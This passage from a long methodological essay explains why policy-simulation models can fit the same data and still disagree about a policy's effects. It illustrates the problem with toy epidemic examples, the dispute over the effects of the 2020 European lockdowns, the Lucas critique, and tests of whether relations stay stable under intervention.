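| Model A | +0.20 | 10,068 | 77,223 | 67,155 |
| Model B | +0.05 | 10,068 | 20,275 | 10,207 |

The calculation leaves out the slowing of an epidemic as more people become immune. This hardly matters over two weeks in a country of ten million, since even 77,223 infections would reach less than 1% of the population.

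Model A's figure for infections averted is more than six times model B's, yet both models give the same number of infections on every observed day. They therefore also give the same test results, hospital admissions and deaths from those infections, so no measure of fit can favour one of them. Any other split of the 0.25 between the order and caution fits just as well, so the records are compatible with every figure for infections averted from zero to 67,155.

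This also happens in models with many more parts. In *System identifiability in a time-evolving agent-based model* (2024), researchers simulated an infection spreading between hospital patients and looked for different sets of parameter values that explained the same observations. They ran the model with each set, with and without a proportional cut in transmission like one that better cleaning might bring. The size of the benefit could depend on which set they used, even though the sets were indistinguishable before the intervention.

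### Compliance and dates that nobody recorded

Records usually show that an order was in force and seldom how many people obeyed it. Suppose now that the order did cause the entire fall, and write

growth rate = 0.20 − k × a

where a is the share of people who comply, from 0 to 1, and k is the effect that the order would have if everybody complied. The infection data fix only the product, k × a = 0.25. If k = 0.25 and a = 1, everyone is already complying and stricter enforcement has nothing left to gain. If k = 0.5 and a = 0.5, half the population is ignoring the order, and full compliance would bring the growth rate down to 0.20 − 0.50 = −0.30. Infections over the 14 days would then total about 3,283 instead of 10,068.

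Unlike in models A and B, the past order had the same effect in both of these cases, but the next order's effect would differ between them. Even with a correct estimate of the past order's effect, a ministry therefore couldn't tell whether to send out inspectors.

Records of when measures were in force can also be wrong. *Uncertainty and Inconsistency of COVID-19 Non-Pharmaceutical Intervention Effects* (Müller, Padberg and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data behind Germany's official evaluation of its pandemic measures. The data set listed no health restrictions in child care in Mecklenburg-Vorpommern in 2020, which contradicts the state government's account. The official analysts had also estimated the delay between a measure and its effect from the data, and the best-fitting delay was minus one day. A measure can't work before it starts unless people anticipate it, so either some of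 the dates were wrong, people were already changing their behaviour, or the method for reconstructing infections blurred the timing.

### Measures that arrive together or never leave

The German evaluation used 51 variables for measures of different kinds and strictness, and tried to estimate how each affected the reproduction number R, the average number of people one infected person infects. Many of these variables rose and fell together.

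Statisticians gauge this overlap with the variance inflation factor, 1/(1 − q), where q is the share of a measure's variation that the other variables predict. They often treat a value above 10 as serious. Some values in the German data exceed 100, so the other variables predict more than 99% of the measure's variation. Its standard error is then more than ten times what it would be if the measure had varied independently of them.

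Müller and colleagues also tested their methods on artificial data generated from the official model, with its estimated effects built in, so they knew which effects the methods should recover. Three methods failed to recover them. They assigned much of the effect of restrictions in public spaces to physical distancing, because both kinds of measure had been in place at some level since early in the pandemic.

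The problem is worse when a measure is in place throughout the data. If the data in the closure example began the day after the order, they would show only infections falling at 0.05 a day, and nobody could calculate even the combined fall of 0.25. The same problem arises in comparisons between places that all adopt a measure at about the same pace. German states vaccinated at almost the same pace, so comparing them could reveal little about the effect of vaccination. Estimates that also used changes over time showed a large effect, but they rely on the assumption that nothing else important changed along with vaccination.

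### The dispute over the first European lockdowns

All of these difficulties arise in an argument about the spring of 2020. *Estimating the effects of non-pharmaceutical interventions on COVID-19 in Europe* (Flaxman, Mishra and colleagues, 2020) examined the effects of five measures in 11 countries up to 4 May 2020: advice on social distancing, self-isolation, school closures, bans on public events, and lockdown. Testing had missed most infections, so the team, based mainly at Imperial College London, estimated them by working backwards from deaths.

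In their model, R has its own starting level in each country and changes only when a measure begins, and does so immediately. Each measure cuts R by the same proportion everywhere, except that the last measure introduced in each country also has an additional effect specific to that country.

On these assumptions, R fell from about 3.8 to an average of 0.66, a reduction of 82%. Lockdown accounted for nearly all of it, with an estimated reduction of 81% (interval 75% to 87%). Flaxman and colleagues said that they could not identify the separate effects of the other four measures because all the measures had begun between 2 and 29 March. They then reran the model with R held at its starting value and compared the death tolls, which gave an estimate of 3.1 million deaths averted (interval 2.8 to 3.5 million).

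In that comparison, as in model A, only a government measure can lower R, so any caution that people adopted on their own counts as an effect of policy. The article describes the run without interventions as illustrative. It notes that R would have fallen somewhat anyway, which makes the figure too high, and that overwhelmed hospitals would have raised the death toll, which makes it too low. The figure spread more widely than these caveats. According to *The coronavirus response*, a commentary published in November 2020, the Belgian state reportedly relied on the article in a court case and said that its policy had saved 120,000 lives in Belgium.

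Sweden adopted four of the measures and never locked down, yet its deaths imply that R fell below 1 there too. Kristian Soltesz and other engineers at Swedish universities ran the published code to test the model on this case. In the published version, the ban on public events cuts R by 71% in Sweden and by less than 2% in each of the other ten countries. The Swedish effect comes from the special term for the last measure.

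Which measure came last in Sweden depends on how the measures are defined. Officials banned gatherings of more than 500 people on 12 March and of more than 50 on 29 March. High schools and universities moved online while schools for younger children stayed open, which modellers might or might not count as a school closure. Depending on these choices, the measure estimated to have curbed Sweden's epidemic is the events ban, the school closure or the advice on distancing. Gustafsson, Jaldén and colleagues (2020), from the same group, point out in *Identifiability issues in estimating the impact of interventions on Covid-19 spread* that, if the model is right, it was a lucky coincidence that countries locked down wherever lockdown worked, and that the only country without a lockdown had a different measure that worked there and nowhere else.

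Gustafsson and colleagues also worked out how much the data could show at best. Taking logarithms turns the model into a linear regression,

log R = log R₀ − (sum of the effects α of the measures in force)

and they supposed, generously, that analysts could work out the number of infections each day. Even then, the lowest achievable variance for the sum of the effects is 6 to 20 times smaller than for any single effect. The reason is simple. Once all the measures are in force, every further day of data is informative about their total, whereas only the few days between one measure and the next help to separate them. All the measures in the study began in March 2020, and most of them within a single week.

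A Bayesian analysis also starts from prior probabilities, and here these strongly favoured explanations in which one effect accounts for nearly all of the reduction in R. The model has six effects, counting the special term for the last measure. Suppose that together they must cut R by about 83%. Gustafsson and colleagues, following a point by Nicholas Lewis, calculated that the prior density is 0.0023 if all six contribute equally and 64.3, about 28,000 times as high, if one accounts for nearly all of the cut. When the data barely distinguish between measures, a prior preference this strong directly affects the results.

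Other critics used a second model that the same Imperial team had built for the United States. In this model R depends on how much people move around, as measured by Google's mobility data, and not directly on the dates of government measures. When the critics fitted it to the 11 European countries, it matched daily deaths about as closely as the original and did better on standard criteria for comparing models. But in this model R fell well before the lockdowns. By the day of lockdown, it was already below 1 in four of the ten countries that locked down, and between 1.0 and 1.3 in another three.

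Like models A and B, these two real models reproduce similar deaths but disagree about what the lockdowns did. The Imperial team suggested combining mobility and lockdown in a single model. The critics did this and also included the other measures. The interval for the effect of lockdown included zero with data up to 5 May, but not with data up to 12 July, when countries were lifting their restrictions.

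The critics' results do not support their conclusion that the original paper had grossly exaggerated the benefits of lockdown. People moved around less partly because of earlier measures and partly because of lockdown itself. Putting mobility into the same regression as lockdown therefore removes from lockdown's estimated effect whatever it achieved by keeping people at home, just as adjusting for the CD4 count removed part of an HIV drug's estimated benefit. The reanalysis does show that the estimate depends heavily on the choice of model.

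Flaxman and colleagues published a reply to the Swedish group in *Nature*. Their original article had already addressed the possible objection that the result came from forcing countries to share an effect. When they gave each country's lockdown its own independent effect, the effects were still large everywhere. But that version of the model doesn't account for people becoming cautious without being told to, because R could still change only on the dates of government measures.

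The two camps disagree less than their tone suggests. The Swedish group accepts that the measures together reduced the spread of the virus, and its own calculation shows that the data determine the total effect far better than the effect of each measure. But that total also covers everything else that changed in March 2020, including people's own caution.

In *Comparing the responses of the UK, Sweden and Denmark to COVID-19* (2021), Mishra, Scott and colleagues from the Imperial team went on to simulate what would have happened if each country had adopted the others' policies. Sweden had relied more on voluntary measures, so the effect of "Sweden's policy" depends partly on how Swedes respond to advice.

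### What later work concluded

The dispute was still open five years later. In *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), published with discussion in a journal of the Royal Statistical Society in 2025, Wood, Wit and colleagues re-examined whether full lockdowns had been necessary to reverse waves of infection in several European countries. They reconstructed infections from deaths, assuming that transmission changes smoothly, and infections appeared to peak earlier than one would expect if lockdown had reversed the wave.

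Discussants objected that a single series of daily deaths can't support so strong a conclusion, and asked for evidence from mobility data, antibody surveys and use of health services. One group wondered whether the smoothness assumption would blur a sudden change. That worry seems well founded, because the deaths that result from one day's infections are spread over several weeks. In the distributions that the Imperial team used, the time from infection to death averages about 24 days, with a standard deviation of about nine and a half. A sharp drop in infections on one date therefore produces much the same pattern of deaths as a gradual decline around that date. The Imperial model assumes sudden changes on known dates and Wood and colleagues assume smooth ones, so each analysis's conclusion about timing depends partly on its assumption.

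Müller and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the mobility reanalysis, applied nine statistical methods to the German data for March 2020 to August 2021. They concluded that the official confidence intervals were much too narrow. Vaccination and the seasons had clear associations with R. Among the restrictions, those in public spaces had the most robust association, but it was hard to distinguish from that of physical distancing. The data were insufficient for most of the other measures. Wide intervals are compatible with large effects as well as with none, so this does not show that the measures did nothing.

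*Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK*, a rapid review of British measures from the same year, shows that little of the literature allows a check of this kind, because many of the modelling studies it covers reported no numerical effect with a confidence interval.

### Which data would separate the explanations

More data of the same kind would help very little. In the closure example, models A and B would still agree on another hundred days with the order in force. In the German data the overlap is not perfect, so enough data would separate the measures, but a variance inflation factor of 100 means that analysts need about 100 times as many independent observations to reach a given precision as they would if the measures were uncorrelated. Daily observations are not independent either. Müller and colleagues found that the official model's errors on one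 day strongly resembled its errors on the next, so a year and a half of daily figures contains much less information than the same number of independent observations would.

A new kind of variation is far more useful. Suppose the ministry closes a randomly chosen half of its regions today and the other half in a week, and that people everywhere are equally cautious. After seven days, daily infections in the regions still open will be e^(0.25 × 7) ≈ 5.8 times those in the closed regions if model A is right, and e^(0.10 × 7) ≈ 2.0 times if model B is right. Without random selection, the ministry would probably close the worst-hit regions first, and endogeneity would return. The regions would also have to be fairly separate, because travel between them would narrow this difference.

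When interventions were not assigned at random, analysts can look for places that happened to act at different times. Brauner and colleagues (2020) used data from 41 countries, which differed in the timing and order of their measures. If all of them had introduced the same measures on the same day, no analysis could have separated the measures' effects.

Difference-in-differences, the usual method for such comparisons, subtracts the change in places without a measure from the change in places with it. If growth fell by 0.25 in a region with the order and by 0.15 in a similar region without one, the order's effect would be 0.10, as in model B. *Comparing modelling approaches for the estimation of government intervention effects in COVID-19* (2023) applied three major methods to data from the United States and got quite different estimates. Methods without an explicit comparison group tended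 to overstate the effects, because people were changing their behaviour voluntarily at the same time.

Staggered dates don't always solve this problem, because countries choose when to act and some measures never enter the data set. Sharma, Mindermann and colleagues (2021), a group that included several members of the original Imperial team, ran 17 sensitivity analyses in *Understanding the effectiveness of government interventions against the resurgence of COVID-19*, some of them to test how far unrecorded measures could distort their estimates. Such checks are informative about omitted factors that resemble the recorded measures, but public alarm that rises on the same day as an order is harder to simulate.

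Analysts can also measure behaviour directly, through mobility data or surveys of how many people each person meets. If contacts fell before the order began, or fell equally in places without one, that is evidence against model A. But a survey that finds people being cautious after the order doesn't establish model B, because the order itself may have persuaded them that the danger was serious. In this third model, caution accounts for 0.15 of the fall, as in model B, but without the order there would have been no caution and infections would have reached 77,223, as in model A. To choose between model B and the third model, analysts need to know why people stayed at home. They can learn this from a comparison with places that had no order, but not from a count of contacts.

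Müller and colleagues recommend that governments plan for this by leaving enough time before and after each measure to observe its effect, and by including a control group where benefits and harms look roughly balanced. Leaving this time is difficult when infections double every three and a half days, because they quadruple each week. Lifting restrictions at different times in different regions is easier, because the epidemic is usually shrinking by then. Researchers can then estimate the effect of removing a measure, but this may differ from the effect of imposing it if people keep their new habits.

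Missing compliance data are easier to obtain. If the order caused the entire 0.25 fall in the growth rate and a reliable survey finds that 80% of people obeyed it, then k = 0.25/0.8 ≈ 0.31, and full compliance would bring the growth rate to about −0.11.

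## Which assumptions let a contrast describe a mechanism, and which more make it a causal estimate?

Suppose the ministry has reliable compliance data and has worked out the effect of its last school closure. To simulate the next closure with the same figures, it must also assume that they will hold under the new policy. Economists have argued about that assumption for more than eighty years, and their arguments apply to any simulator that includes people.

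### Equations that survive a change elsewhere

Haavelmo (1944), in *The Degree of Permanence of Economic Laws*, imagines a series of speed tests with a car on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate relation between gas pedal position and top speed, and a driver could use it to hold a chosen speed. But the relation does not explain how the car works, and it may break down as soon as any part of the car changes. Haavelmo says such a relation has very little autonomy. The laws of friction and thermodynamics have much more, because each describes how some parts of the car behave whatever happens to the others.

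A toy epidemic (with invented figures) shows why this matters for simulated policies. Let s be 1 when schools are closed and 0 when they are open, and let c be the number of people an average person meets in a day:

c = 10 − 4s

growth rate = 0.05c − 0.30

Substituting the first equation into the second gives

growth rate = 0.20 − 0.20s

Haavelmo calls a relation derived in this way confluent. The combined equation fits the records of infections and closures exactly as well as the original pair does. Suppose parents respond to the next closure by gathering their children in one another's houses, so that contacts fall by only 2. An analyst with the pair can replace the first equation with c = 10 − 2s, keep the second, and get a growth rate of 0.10 during the closure. An analyst with only the combined equation will still predict zero growth, because that equation has no separate term for how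 parents respond. Balke and Pearl's method also depends on this kind of replacement in the firing squad example, where they could overwrite Bob's equation only because the prisoner's equation stayed the same.

The records can't show which equations are autonomous, since the pair and the combined equation describe the same past. Haavelmo argues that neither mathematics nor pure logic can settle the question. An analyst needs factual knowledge of the thing being modelled, and he calls the work "an art". Autonomy is also a matter of degree. The second equation above holds however parents behave, but it would fail if a more contagious variant arrived. A relation that has held for decades may have little autonomy if nothing in that time disturbed the conditions it depends on.

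### People who learn about the policy

Unlike the parts of a car, people may find out that a policy has changed and adjust. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), built a criticism of macroeconomic simulation on this fact, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. One of its examples concerns the Phillips curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Here is a simplified version with invented figures:

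unemployment = 6 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

When prices rise faster than people expect, sellers mistake part of the rise for stronger demand for their own goods and produce more. If people fully expect the inflation, sellers don't make this mistake and unemployment is 6%.

For many years inflation fluctuates around 2%, and 2% is what people expect. An analyst who has no data on expectations fits an equation to the records and gets

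unemployment = 7 − 0.5 × inflation

The equation fits the data perfectly. The analyst then simulates a permanent rise in inflation from 2% to 6%, and unemployment falls from 6% to 4%. If the government adopts the policy, the prediction is right in the first year. Then people come to expect 6% inflation, and unemployment returns to 6% while inflation stays high. Refitting the equation would now give 9 − 0.5 × inflation.

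In Lucas's own model, the slope can change as well as the constant. Sellers see the price of their own product but must guess how much of any rise is general inflation. Their response is proportional to τ²/(σ² + τ²), where τ² is the variance of relative prices and σ² is the variance of the general price level around what people expected. If the two variances are equal, this factor is 1/2. If a new policy then triples σ², the factor falls to 1/4, because sellers now attribute more of each price rise to inflation.

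In the notation used earlier, Lucas's point is that θ depends on the policy rule g. The contrast that matters is

Y(g₁; θ(g₁)) − Y(g₀; θ(g₀))

whereas the usual simulation takes one θ, estimated under the old rule, and uses it in both runs.

The error can go in either direction. Lucas also examined estimates of how much an investment tax credit, which makes new equipment cheaper, would raise investment. The estimates assumed that firms would regard any credit as permanent. But governments use such credits in recessions, and a temporary credit is meant to make firms buy equipment sooner. Lucas calculated that, with a cost of capital of 14% a year and depreciation of 15%, a credit that comes and goes frequently would have about seven times the effect of a permanent one. A credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one would have about 4.5 times the effect.

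A good forecasting record does not answer this criticism. Lucas accepted that the large models of the time forecast well over short periods, partly because forecasters refitted the equations often and shifted the constants whenever recent errors ran in one direction. Nobody can make such corrections for a policy that has not yet taken effect. Lucas did think that economists could predict the effects of a rule that the government announces and people understand, because they can then work out how people would respond. He wrote that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond "must take the latter into their confidence".

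The Lucas critique and endogeneity are separate problems. Endogeneity arises because past governments set policy in response to events. Balke and Pearl point out that it can mislead an analyst even about a purely physical system, in which nobody learns and no parameter changes. In a house with a thermostat, the boiler works hardest on the coldest days, so a naive comparison might suggest that heating makes the weather cold. The Lucas critique concerns what happens to the equations after policy changes, so it would still apply if past policies had been random.

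### Sims's reply, and modest interventions

Christopher Sims later recalled in *Monetary Policy Models* that many economists concluded they had nothing useful to offer a central bank choosing next month's interest rate. They compared only permanent rules. In *Policy Analysis with Econometric Models*, Sims (1982) argued that this was an overreaction and called the critique a "cautionary footnote" to the usual methods.

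Part of the argument is that a model can include the effects of expectations without describing expectations. In the Phillips curve example, analysts who kept fitting equations while the government pushed inflation up would soon find that unemployment depends on the gap between current inflation and its recent average. Simulating a permanent rise in inflation with that equation gives a temporary fall in unemployment, which is roughly right, and the analysts need not know why. But they need data from the inflationary policy to find the equation, so they cannot warn the first government to try it.

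Sims also doubted that governments often make the kind of change Lucas described. A permanent change of rule is by definition rare. Most policy moves back and forth with elections and committee votes, and the public knows this, so the historical record already contains people's reactions to such moves. For a truly unprecedented change, Sims agreed that analysts must rely on strong assumptions about behaviour, but this is the ordinary danger of extrapolating any statistical model far beyond its data. A policy may be outside past experience even if no single step is unusual. If a policy variable normally rises or falls at random by about 3% a quarter, a jump of 25% would plainly be new, and so would twelve successive rises of 3%.

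In an interview with the Richmond Fed, the economist Eric Leeper described two bad reactions to the critique. Some economists gave up on policy analysis, while others built models with explicit households and firms and felt free to "fine-tune the way we always wanted to". Leeper thought it more useful to ask which parts of a model remain trustworthy after an unexpected intervention, and said few people had done so.

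Leeper and Zha (2003), in *Modest policy interventions*, propose a test of whether an intervention would make people suspect a new policy regime. In their theoretical model, the central bank follows one of two regimes, with low or high growth in the money supply, and the public infers which is in force from the bank's actions. An intervention therefore has a direct effect, with beliefs about the regime held fixed, and may also have an effect through changed beliefs. An ordinary linear model gives only the direct effect. Leeper and Zha divide it by the standard deviation that such effects have normally had over the same period. They call the intervention modest if the result is well below 2 in absolute value, because people then have no reason to suspect a new regime.

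In one experiment, money grows by an average of about 3% a year in the first regime and 13% in the second, and the public starts out 98% sure that it is in the first. The bank then expands the money supply by two-thirds of a standard deviation more than expected, every month for four years. No single month looks unusual, but by the end the public gives the first regime a probability of only 4%. This change in beliefs lowers output by nearly 4%, which cancels the direct gain. In a second experiment, the bank delivers the same total expansion in four very large monthly surprises. People briefly believe the regime has changed but soon return to their old view, and after four years the effect of beliefs is tiny. The linear model is therefore less reliable for a small but persistent intervention than for a large but brief one.

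Leeper and Zha then applied the measure to the United States. In September 1990 the Federal Reserve's main interest rate was 8.20%. Holding it there for four years would have required ever larger departures from the bank's usual behaviour, and the measure for output was −7.09, far outside the modest range. A tighter policy lasting four months, with a rate of 8.70% in October and 8.95% until January, gave −0.69 for output and −1.49 for prices. Yet this modest policy implied a 53% chance of a recession in 1991, compared with 27% under the path the bank actually chose.

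The measure is a warning and can be wrong in both directions. When Leeper and Zha moved the two regimes closer together to match American data, the four-year expansion had a similar direct effect but hardly changed beliefs. Conversely, if people are already unsure which regime they are in, even a small intervention may change their beliefs. The measure also needs a history of similar actions. A ministry that has never closed its schools has no normal variation to compare an eight-week closure with.

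### Why a significant gap may add nothing

Analysts often put error bars around a simulated difference and call it significant if the bars exclude zero. Hendry and Pretis show that in a simple linear model this test repeats one that the analysts have already done. Take the model

yₜ = β₀ + β₁xₜ + λyₜ₋₁ + εₜ

where y is the outcome, x is the policy variable and ε is random error. The analysts estimate the coefficients (estimates have hats) from data up to date T. They then project the next value of y with the policy variable at x and again with it at x + δ:

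ŷ = β̂₀ + β̂₁x + λ̂y_T

ŷ* = β̂₀ + β̂₁(x + δ) + λ̂y_T

Subtracting gives

ŷ* − ŷ = β̂₁δ

Everything else cancels, including the starting value y_T, so the difference would be the same even if somebody had measured y_T badly. The analysts choose δ, which makes it a known number, and the standard error of the gap is δ times the standard error of β̂₁. For a positive δ, the t-statistic, which is an estimate divided by its standard error, is therefore

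t = β̂₁δ / (δ × SE(β̂₁)) = β̂₁ / SE(β̂₁)

The simulated gap has the same t-statistic as β̂₁ in the original regression. If β̂₁ is 0.5 with a standard error of 0.2, a policy change of 1 unit gives a gap with a t-statistic of 2.5. A change of 100 units gives a gap of 50 with a standard error of 20, and the t-statistic is still 2.5, so either every scenario is significant or none is.

Over several periods the gap becomes β̂₁(1 + λ̂ + … + λ̂ⁿ⁻¹)δ. Its standard error also depends on the estimate of λ, but δ still cancels when the gap is divided by its standard error. That result changes if δ is uncertain, as when analysts draw many possible future temperatures from a climate model. The extra uncertainty can make the gap insignificant even though β̂₁ is significant. The result also doesn't carry over to an epidemic model, where infections multiply and the starting state doesn't cancel from the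 gap.

The test also does not protect against the problem Lucas raised. Hendry and Pretis generated artificial data from a known process, estimated the model on 50 dates and simulated a higher value of the policy variable over the next ten. They then let the process change in response, so that people's reaction cancelled the intervention. The projected gap was smooth, always above zero and apparently significant, but the policy had essentially no effect on the outcome.

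### Four ways the other variables can respond

Most models contain more than one explanatory variable, and the others may respond to the policy. Hendry and Pretis mention the Bank of England, which raises interest rates to reduce demand and thereby inflation. Let y be inflation, x₁ the interest rate and x₂ demand. Leaving out last period's inflation, which their equations also include, the system is

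y = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε

x₂ = π₀ + π₁x₁ + u

Suppose β₁ = −0.1, β₂ = 0.5 and π₁ = −0.8 (invented figures). A rate one point higher then lowers inflation by 0.1 directly. It is also associated with demand that is 0.8 lower, which lowers inflation by a further 0.4.

One analyst estimates the first equation correctly, simulates a one-point rise with demand unchanged, and gets β₁δ, or −0.1. Another leaves out demand and regresses inflation on the interest rate. Substituting the second equation into the first shows that the coefficient will be β₁ + β₂π₁, so the simulated change is −0.5. Which analyst is right depends on what demand does when the bank raises the rate from 3% to 4%.

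| What happens when the bank acts | True change in inflation | Correct equation, demand unchanged | Equation without demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand doesn't respond | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Demand responds as in the past | −0.5 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| Demand responds in a new way | +0.7 | −0.1 | −0.5 |
| The inflation equation itself shifts | 0 | −0.1 | −0.5 |

Demand might not respond to a change in the interest rate if the two moved together in the past only because something else drove both. In a currency crisis, for example, a central bank may raise its rate to defend the currency while frightened households cut their spending. If the bank later raises its rate in a quiet year, demand does not change. The true change is then β₁δ, as the correct equation predicts. The equation without demand is wrong by β₂π₁δ, which is omitted-variable bias.

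If higher rates do reduce demand, and keep doing so to the same extent, demand falls by 0.8 and the true change is (β₁ + β₂π₁)δ = −0.5. The equation without demand now gives the right answer. The correct equation is off by 0.4 because it measures only the part of the effect that bypasses demand, and the bank wants the whole effect. An analyst can keep demand in the model and still get −0.5 by simulating both equations together, so that the higher rate lowers demand in the simulation. Leaving out some of the variables that respond to the policy while keeping others will usually give a wrong answer.

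In the third row, the link between the interest rate and demand changes when the bank acts. Suppose households start to fix their mortgage rates, so that each point of the interest rate lowers demand by only 0.2. Under the old link, a 3% rate lowered demand by 2.4, but under the new link a 4% rate lowers it by only 0.8. Demand therefore rises by 1.6, which adds 0.8 to inflation. After the direct effect of −0.1, inflation is 0.7 higher, so both analysts get even the direction wrong. The error can be much larger than the effect either analyst was trying to predict because the new link applies to the whole interest rate, not only to the extra point.

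The last row assumes that demand responds as before but β₀ rises by 0.5, perhaps because people take the bank's move as a sign of coming inflation. This rise cancels the simulated fall of 0.5. In Lucas's Phillips curve example, higher expected inflation likewise shifted the constant in the unemployment equation. Neither including nor omitting demand solves the problem, because both analysts rely on an inflation equation that has changed.

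### Testing whether a relation is stable

Past data can show whether a link between two variables held when one of them jumped. Hendry and Pretis describe a test of this and apply it to the wage share of British national income from 1861 to 2006. One equation explains the wage share by its previous value, unemployment and inflation, and a shorter one omits inflation. Their scenario lowers unemployment by two percentage points a year from 2007, when the financial crisis began to push it up.

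The coefficient on unemployment is −0.11 in the fuller equation and −0.18 in the shorter one, both with a standard error of 0.06. Lower unemployment therefore raises the wage share in the first year by about 0.22% in the fuller equation and 0.36% in the shorter one. The t-statistics are about −1.8 and −3, so at the usual threshold the first-year effect is statistically significant only in the shorter equation, whatever the size of the cut in unemployment.

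The shorter equation could still be right about the whole effect if inflation responds to unemployment in a stable way. To check this, Hendry and Pretis proceed as follows:

1. They create a step indicator for each year, a variable that equals 1 up to that year and 0 afterwards.
2. They look for the steps that explain jumps in unemployment. With 146 observations there are 145 candidate steps, too many to estimate at once, so the software adds them in blocks and keeps only those that pass a strict threshold. It finds four, dated 1920, 1929, 1938 and 1977, where chance alone would produce fewer than one.
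3. They add those four steps to an equation that explains inflation by unemployment. If the link is stable, a jump in unemployment should affect inflation only through unemployment itself, so the steps should add nothing.

The steps are jointly significant at the 0.1% level. The link shifted when unemployment jumped, so the scenario from the shorter equation is unreliable. The fuller equation isn't a safe alternative because it fails several standard checks. A more detailed model of real wages that David Hendry and Jennifer Castle had built passes tests of invariance and predicts a larger gain from lower unemployment than either equation.

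The second application is to farming in Indonesia from 1962 to 2012. The policy variable is temperature variability, and the scenario raises it by two standard deviations (0.23 units). Agricultural growth falls by 1.7 percentage points a year in an equation that also includes rainfall, and by 2.6 in one that doesn't. Rainfall tends to be lower when temperature varies more, by 15.84 mm per unit, so the scenario implies 0.23 × 15.84 ≈ 3.6 mm less rain. Each millimetre less is associated with a 0.25-point drop in growth, which accounts for the 0.9-point difference between the two estimates.

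This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the algebra of omitted variables makes the two calculations give almost the same result on the same data. The more important question is whether rainfall would respond to more variable temperatures. Hendry and Pretis test the stability of the link with indicators for single years, and the test does not reject stability (p = 0.41). But this evidence is weak. They found four unusual years among 51, using a 5% threshold at which chance would produce two or three. A third factor such as El Niño, which brings drought to Indonesia, might also drive both variables. If both followed it closely, the link could pass the test and still fail when something else made temperatures more variable. The first row of the table would then apply, and 1.7 would be the better estimate.

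The test also can't examine the link to an unrecorded variable, although analysts can still test whether the coefficients of their existing model are stable. It also needs past jumps in the policy variable, because a relation that held through small changes may not hold through a large one.

### What each reading requires

A scenario contrast supports a structural reading, as a description of what the modelled mechanism would produce, if five conditions hold:

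1. The decision-maker can carry out the rule. Anyone can check this by comparing the rule with the information available on the day and with the ministry's legal and practical powers.
2. Analysts can change one equation at a time. They must be able to replace the equation for school contacts without having to alter the one for how contacts spread infection. Experiments that change one part of the system can support this, but the usual records can't, as Haavelmo's argument shows, so analysts mostly have to argue for it from knowledge of the process.
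3. The remaining equations are invariant to the policy. Tests on past jumps can disprove this, and Leeper and Zha's measure can warn that a policy is unusual enough to change beliefs. For a policy without precedent, analysts can only argue for it.
4. The starting state is credible. This is the easiest condition to test, for example with antibody surveys of how many people have already had the infection. It matters little in a linear model, where the starting value cancels, but a great deal in an epidemic. In the two-week closure example, doubling the initial 1,000 daily infections would double the number of infections averted.
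5. The model omits no channel that responds to the policy. If closing schools keeps nurses at home, hospitals will treat fewer patients, and a model without nurses will miss the resulting deaths. Analysts can measure any channel that they think of, but no test can show that they have thought of them all.

To treat a contrast as a causal estimate, analysts also need evidence that establishes its size in the population where the policy will apply. Models A and B of the closure order could both meet all five conditions. The voluntary caution in model B doesn't respond to the order, so model A doesn't omit any channel that responds to it. Yet their estimates of infections averted differ more than sixfold.

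Analysts can get evidence of a policy's causal effect by assigning the policy at random, or from observational records that satisfy the conditions for the g-formula, some of which can't be tested with data. For some questions about monetary policy, analysts need only a few well-measured responses rather than a complete model.

A week of closures in randomly chosen regions would let the ministry estimate the effect on epidemic growth in its own population. Estimating the deaths avoided by an eight-week national closure would still require assuming that parents who keep their children apart for one week will do so for eight.

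## How much of a model must be known to answer one policy question?

To plan its eight-week closure, the ministry needs to know whether parents will keep their children apart for that long, but not their reasons or how they divide up childcare. The economist Jacob Marschak stated the general principle in 1953. The answer to a policy question may depend only on some combination of a model's parameters, and an analyst who can estimate that combination doesn't need to estimate each parameter separately. James Heckman later called this Marschak's maxim.

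### A tax on soft drinks

Suppose a government taxes soft drinks at t cents a litre. Buyers pay a price p and buy a − bp million litres a year. Sellers keep p − t and supply d(p − t) million litres. Setting the two quantities equal gives

p = (a + dt) / (b + d)

sales = ad / (b + d) − t × bd / (b + d)

The treasury wants to know how much money the tax will raise, which is t times sales. It needs only the level of sales without a tax and the drop in sales for each extra cent, bd/(b + d). If the tax has changed in the past for reasons unrelated to demand, the treasury can work out both from its own receipts. If it finds that sales are 50 − t million litres, a tax of 10 cents leaves sales of 40 million litres and raises 4 million euros.

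Two quite different markets would produce these receipts (all figures are invented):

| | a | b | d | Sales | Rise in shop price from a 10-cent tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market 1 | 75 | 1.5 | 3 | 50 − t | 6.7 cents |
| Market 2 | 150 | 3 | 1.5 | 50 − t | 3.3 cents |

The treasury can't tell from the receipts which market the country has, but it doesn't need to know that to answer the revenue question. If a minister asks how much of the tax shoppers will pay, the answer depends on the market, so the treasury needs records of shop prices as well. If the minister proposes a price cap instead, sales will be whatever sellers are willing to supply at the capped price, so the treasury needs to know d but not how buyers respond.

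It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a model is identified without saying what it will be used for. According to *Identification and Counterfactual Analysis in Incomplete Models with Support and Moment Restrictions* (2026), any counterfactual analysis must specify how the outcome arises under the new policy and which feature of that outcome the analyst wants to know.

The maxim has a limit when a proposed policy lies outside the range of past experience. If past taxes ran from 5 to 15 cents, the receipts are good evidence about a tax of 12 cents. For a tax of 40 cents, the treasury has to assume that sales keep falling in a straight line beyond the range it has observed.

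### Three firms that behave alike

The soft drinks model has only three parameters, but the same thing happens in much larger models. Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, studied models of people or firms that repeatedly choose among a few options while looking ahead. One of their examples is a firm that decides each period whether to be in a market. The firm pays a cost to enter and a fixed cost in each later period that it stays, and it receives a scrap value for its equipment when it leaves.

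An analyst can see how often firms enter and leave when demand is high, medium or low. Costs and scrap values are seldom on record, so researchers usually set one of them to zero and estimate the rest. Kalouptsidi and colleagues invented a firm, calculated its behaviour and then estimated its costs in two such ways:

| | Entry cost | Fixed cost | Scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True firm | 9 | 5.5 | 10 |
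| Estimate with scrap value set to zero | −0.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Estimate with fixed cost set to zero | 113.5 | 0 | 120 |

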